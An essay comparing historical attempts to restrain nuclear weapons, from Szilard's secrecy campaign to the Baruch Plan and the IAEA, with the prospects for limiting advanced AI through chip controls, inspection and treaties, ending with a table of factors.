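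The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China, and tightened the limits in November. Nvidia's forecast in August already assumed no sales to Chinese data centres in the next quarter, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA’s AI Empire Crushes Q2 Estimates As Data Center Demand Soars* (2026). American rules may not be the only reason, since China also wants its companies to buy Chinese chips. The shortage seems to hold Chinese developers back. But the controls are meant to preserve an American lead, and chips barred from China can still be sold to a data centre in Texas. The controls are therefore evidence that governments can slow one party down, but provide little evidence about whether they can slow everyone. They also give China a reason to make its own chips, much as the Soviet Union went looking for its own uranium.

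The biggest data centres are at least hard to hide. In September the research group Epoch AI ranked Colossus 2, which belongs to Elon Musk's AI company, as the largest in operation, at about 946 megawatts (*Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*). That is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Robichaud thinks outsiders can locate and observe sites like this, but says it is hard to tell what the computers are being used for.

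### Szilard's campaign for silence

Leo Szilard tried to hold back knowledge before anyone had material to control. In 1935 he proposed to the head of physics at Oxford that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries should share dangerous results only with one another. He predicted that many people would think it "premature to take some action until it will be too late". He had also patented the chain reaction and given the patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. Ord finds that the patent made very little difference.

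After the discovery of fission, physicists knew that a chain reaction was possible only if a splitting nucleus released enough neutrons to split others. In *Scientists with a secret*, the historian Spencer Weart uses the physicists' papers to reconstruct their debate over whether to keep such research secret. When Szilard first suggested secrecy to Enrico Fermi, Fermi answered, "Nuts!" Both men wanted to be cautious, but Fermi thought this meant playing down an unlikely danger, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the worst.

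On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris that he might later send a cable asking him not to publish. Fermi wrote to Joliot-Curie two days later and didn't mention secrecy. No cable came for weeks, and the French team assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea. In mid-March they published the news that fission releases neutrons.

The New York group had just found the same thing. Fermi disliked secrecy but went along with the majority, and the group asked the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal, to hold back its papers. Szilard's friends then approached the other physicists whose cooperation they needed. Two leading British physicists promised support, and a rival team in Washington agreed. Niels Bohr agreed too, although he doubted that fission could cause a great explosion or that anyone could keep it from military experts. On 31 March Szilard's friends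 cabled Paris with a plan. Authors would still send papers to journals, to establish who had been first, but the journals would not print them, and laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange copies privately.

Joliot-Curie replied that the proposal was "very reasonable but comes too late". In February, an American news service had reported the Washington team's work and wrongly implied that the team had made the French discovery first. Szilard explained that the Washington result was harmless and asked again, but Joliot-Curie answered that they should publish.

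Joliot-Curie's team had several reasons to publish. He believed in open science, and they thought a bomb was many years away. They needed to be first with their discoveries to get money for research on nuclear power. They found it hard to believe that every laboratory would keep to a pact that, as far as they knew, came from two refugees on the fringes of an American university. Even if every laboratory did, they expected the private copies of papers to reach Germany and the Soviet Union.

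On 22 April, *Nature* published the French estimate of how many neutrons each fission releases. Within days, scientists in Germany had written to two ministries about it, and a physicist in Britain decided to warn his government. Weart concludes that Szilard had come "within an inch of success". He did come close to an agreement, but it is less clear whether one would have delayed the bomb, because fission itself was public and the idea of a chain reaction followed easily from it.

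The first attempt at self-censorship largely collapsed in 1939 with Joliot-Curie's refusal, as OSTI's *Leo Szilard* describes, but a second attempt worked. In early 1940 Szilard withheld a paper he had written on reactors and persuaded a graduate student to hold back his thesis. When he asked Fermi to keep quiet about how well graphite would work in a reactor, Fermi "really lost his temper", but a senior colleague took Szilard's side. Szilard also stopped a paper by Louis Turner of Princeton that pointed the way to plutonium.

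That June another team published its discovery of element 93, a major clue to the same idea, and physicists as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit, a physicist at Wisconsin, then wrote to the editors of scientific journals on his own initiative and asked them to send him anything on fission before printing it. Within weeks his committee controlled everything Americans published on the subject. The official history, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, says that the arrangement was entirely voluntary and was still nominally in force in June 1945.

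Weart thinks the graphite result might have changed the course of the war if Fermi had published it and the Germans had corrected their mistake. But the Germans seem to have missed the accurate figure that Soviet physicists published, so perhaps they would have missed Fermi's too.

The silence was also itself a clue, as Georgii Flerov's warning to Stalin showed. It was easy to notice, since TIME had reported the "voluntary censorship" and said that the *Physical Review* now came out once a month instead of twice. A smaller omission had the same effect in 1945, when Groves had a sentence about an unexpected problem with the American reactors removed from the second edition of the Smyth Report. Ord says that Soviet readers compared the two editions line by line, and that the missing sentence showed them the problem was important.

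### What AI developers can keep to themselves

Breit could silence the field because it was small. A few dozen people did the important work, and one editor handled nearly all the important American papers. The timing also helped, because France was falling to the German army. Ernest Lawrence told Breit that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier.

AI has far more researchers in far more countries than nuclear technology did, and Zaidi and Dafoe note that its methods are much more public. Companies keep some methods secret, but their staff move to competitors and take what they know with them. Many developers also release a model's weights, the numbers set during training that make the model work. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that these open models were about four months behind the best closed ones.

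Ord estimates that the main ideas of the American and British bomb programmes reached the Soviet Union between two months and two years after each breakthrough, despite wartime security. Four months is towards the fast end of that range. He infers that an AI developer which plans to build a powerful system first and make it safe just before the end would have almost no lead in which to do the safety work.

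Leaks also matter more in AI than they did for nuclear weapons. Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a description of the bomb, but the Soviets still had to find uranium and build factories. A model's weights are the finished product, so anyone with a copy needs only enough computers to run it, and nobody can recall a copy once it is public. Even a company that keeps its weights secret has to let customers use its model, and competitors can learn from the answers. The Manhattan Project had nothing to sell and could hide nearly everything until Hiroshima.

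Lew Kowarski, who worked with Joliot-Curie, described French and American nuclear research before the war as "a kind of collaboration by publication" (Atomic Heritage Foundation's *World War II*). Today's AI companies are more closely connected. They use the same published methods, hire from one another and train on one another's outputs, so if five of them reach a new capability within a few months, that is weak evidence that any of them would have reached it alone.

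This offers little reassurance to anyone who wants to hold AI back, because even if one company gives up, the others already have most of what they need.

### Why the Baruch Plan failed

The Acheson-Lilienthal Report, written by American experts in March 1946, argued that inspection would not be enough. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, it proposed a United Nations agency that would own all the world's nuclear raw material and carry out every dangerous activity itself. Countries could run power stations on material the agency had made useless for weapons, which experts at the time wrongly believed was possible. The agency would spread its plants among several countries so that no single country would end up with all of them if the scheme broke down.

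President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for the report and rewrote it. Under his version, mining and refining would return to private companies, violators would face "immediate, swift, and sure punishment", and the Soviet Union would lose the veto it could have used to block that punishment. The plan would begin with a survey of Soviet resources, and the United States would give up its bombs only at the end.

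The Soviet Union answered within days with a plan that reversed the order of the steps. All countries would renounce atomic weapons and destroy them within three months, and each government would punish its own offenders. Historians doubt that the Soviet government expected anyone to accept this. In December 1946 ten countries voted for the Baruch Plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which everyone understood as a veto.

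Baruch's plan failed partly because of the order of its steps. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, pointed out that the Soviet Union had only two secrets to bargain with, how far its scientists had got and how much uranium it had. The plan required it to reveal both before the United States gave up anything, and the Americans could then have walked away.

A better sequence would not have solved a harder problem, which was that inspectors who could see enough to reassure Washington would also have learned where to bomb the Soviet Union. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine any arrangement that would have given the Americans enough information without seeming to threaten the Soviet Union's existence.

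Neither government much wanted an agreement, either. American officials relied on the bomb to defend Europe and expected to be ahead for years. Andrei Gromyko, who presented the Soviet plan, said forty years later that he was certain Stalin "would not have given up the creation of his own atomic bomb". Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that more competent diplomacy probably wouldn't have helped, and that an agreement would have needed a very different world, perhaps one in which Stalin had died in 1945. They admit that they know much less about the Soviet side than the American one, and that this is a single case.

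Some people wanted to stop the Soviet bomb by force instead. Several American generals favoured a preventive war, and the philosopher Bertrand Russell, known for his pacifism, called for the United States to threaten one. But the American public was tired of war.

In 1952 the United Nations dissolved the commission that had debated the plan. The International Atomic Energy Agency followed in 1957 with much weaker powers. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026) suggests that a monopoly over a dangerous technology may be far less feasible than partial, targeted enforcement. The agency's record supports this up to a point. Under its basic rules, each country declares which sites inspectors may visit, and in the 1990s the agency discovered secret work in Romania, North Korea and Iraq. It then wrote stricter rules, which 140 countries have accepted. By Robichaud's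 estimate, a strong system took three decades and several shocks to develop, and there may be less time to develop one for AI.

### What inspectors could check

In May 2023 the founders of OpenAI wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA for superintelligence efforts". Robichaud replied that nuclear inspectors know what they are looking for. There is no similar agreement about which AI work is unsafe, and a dangerous system might be an ordinary commercial product.

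*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) tries to avoid this problem by starting with the chips, and describes ways to find and monitor the AI chips that already exist. It includes the full text of a treaty that would ban developing superintelligence until it can be done safely. Governments would introduce the treaty in stages.

The Baruch Plan ran into trouble over the order in which each side would make concessions, but agreeing on an order might be somewhat easier for AI. In 1946 the United States had the bomb, while the Soviet Union had only secrets to give up. Today the United States and China both have chips they could declare at the start, and neither has a superintelligence it would have to surrender at the end.

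The conflict between openness and security would remain. Lamberth and Scharre (2023) apply it to AI, but add that states have sometimes limited weapons despite it. For AI, how serious the conflict is probably depends on what the inspectors want to know. The location of a giant data centre is hardly a secret, so a country loses little by confirming it. But to find out what the chips are computing, inspectors might need access to a company's most valuable methods or a government's military work. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* warns that the difficulties of verifying limits on advanced AI may not have technical solutions.

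Small sites are another serious worry. Suppose, for illustration, that training a forbidden model takes three months in the largest data centre. A hidden site with 1% of the computing power would need 300 months, or 25 years. If better methods halve the computing needed every year, then after *t* years the hidden site would need 300 / 2^t months.

| Years after the limit is set | Computing needed, compared with the start | Time at the hidden site |
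| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100% | 25 years |
| 3 | 12.5% | About 3 years |
| 5 | 3.1% | About 9 months |
| 7 | 0.8% | About 10 weeks |

On these assumptions, a limit that was safe when governments agreed to it would be nearly useless seven years later. Governments could keep lowering the limit, but it would then affect more and more ordinary businesses. A treaty might slow the improvement in methods, because researchers would have fewer large machines to experiment on, and the table would then overstate how quickly the limit becomes useless. Nuclear inspectors had to deal with better methods too, but no method lets a country make a bomb without fissile material.

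The strongest objection in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* is political. The paper finds no clear example of major powers restricting a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. Biological weapons fit this pattern, since the United States gave them up when it had nuclear weapons. But major powers have rarely made a serious attempt at such restrictions. Truman, for example, never proposed a ban on testing hydrogen bombs. The paper turns instead to an international monopoly, which is close to what Oppenheimer's group wanted in 1946. Signore Galilei doubts that such a monopoly is feasible.

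### A bomb earned nothing

In 1939 Bohr said that building an atomic bomb would require turning the whole United States into a factory. The American programme ended up costing about 0.4% of GDP in its peak year and about 0.75% of one year's GDP in total.

After the first quarter, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta expected to invest about $725 billion in 2026, 77% more than in 2025 (Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*). Amazon later raised its plan to about $220 billion (Fortune's *Andy Jassy said Amazon will spend $220 billion this year*), and Alphabet raised its plan to $195 billion to $205 billion (SiliconANGLE's *Alphabet’s stock sinks after it bumps up AI infrastructure spending yet again*).

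If American GDP is about $31 trillion, $725 billion is 2.3% of it. That is nearly six times the Manhattan Project's share in its peak year, and about three times the whole project's share. The comparison overstates AI's share a little, because some of the money goes on warehouses and other things, and some of the data centres are abroad. Even so, cost is clearly not stopping anyone in this group from trying.

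Sales are a large part of the reason. Ord compares the decision to build a bomb to an auction in which every bidder pays, including the losers, because a government that spent too little lost its money and got no weapon. Suppose a project costs C, has a chance p of success and is worth V if it succeeds. It is worth starting only if pV is greater than C. If the project costs 100 and success is worth 500, the chance of success has to be above 20%.

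An AI company also earns some amount R along the way, so it only needs pV + R to be greater than C. If R is 60, the chance of success has to be above 8%. If R is 100 or more, the company can go ahead without believing in superintelligence. Doubts about whether the bomb was feasible stopped most governments from paying for one, but similar doubts about superintelligence needn't stop a company whose current models make money.

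Investors could still slow AI down faster than a treaty if they lost confidence, because much of the current investment depends on income that companies expect but don't yet have. Companies are also easier to restrain than states in one respect, because a government can pass laws that bind them, and no one had that power over Stalin. Zaidi and Dafoe expect the private sector to keep pushing AI forward whatever governments do. That seems too strong, though a government that gains from the industry may not want to stop it.

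They list other differences that could matter as much as money. A country with enough nuclear weapons to retaliate after any attack gains little from more of them, but AI has no obvious point at which more stops being useful. People had also seen what the bomb did to two cities before they debated how to control it. But they think AI could be easier to control in one respect, because today's great powers know more about each other than Truman and Stalin did and their interests conflict less completely.

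| Factor | Is AI easier or harder to hold back than nuclear weapons? | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Supply of the key material | Easier at the factory | Very few firms can make the most advanced chips |
| Use of the material | Harder | Ordinary businesses buy chips by the million, while fissile material has few other uses |
| Finding large sites | About the same for now | The biggest data centres are conspicuous, but better methods may make smaller ones sufficient |
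| Secrecy | Harder | Publications, staff and open models spread advances within months |
| Theft | Harder | Stolen weights are a finished product, while a stolen bomb design still needs fissile material |
| Inspection | Harder | Counting chips is easier than telling what they compute, and nobody has agreed what to forbid |
| Cost | Harder | Customers and investors pay along the way, while a bomb earned nothing |
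| Who builds it | Easier in principle | Governments can make laws for companies, but had no such power over a rival state |
| Military value | Harder | There is no clear point at which a country has enough AI |
| Visible harm | Harder | No AI disaster has shocked people as Hiroshima did |
| Relations between the main powers | Probably easier | They know more about each other than the United States and the Soviet Union did in 1946 |
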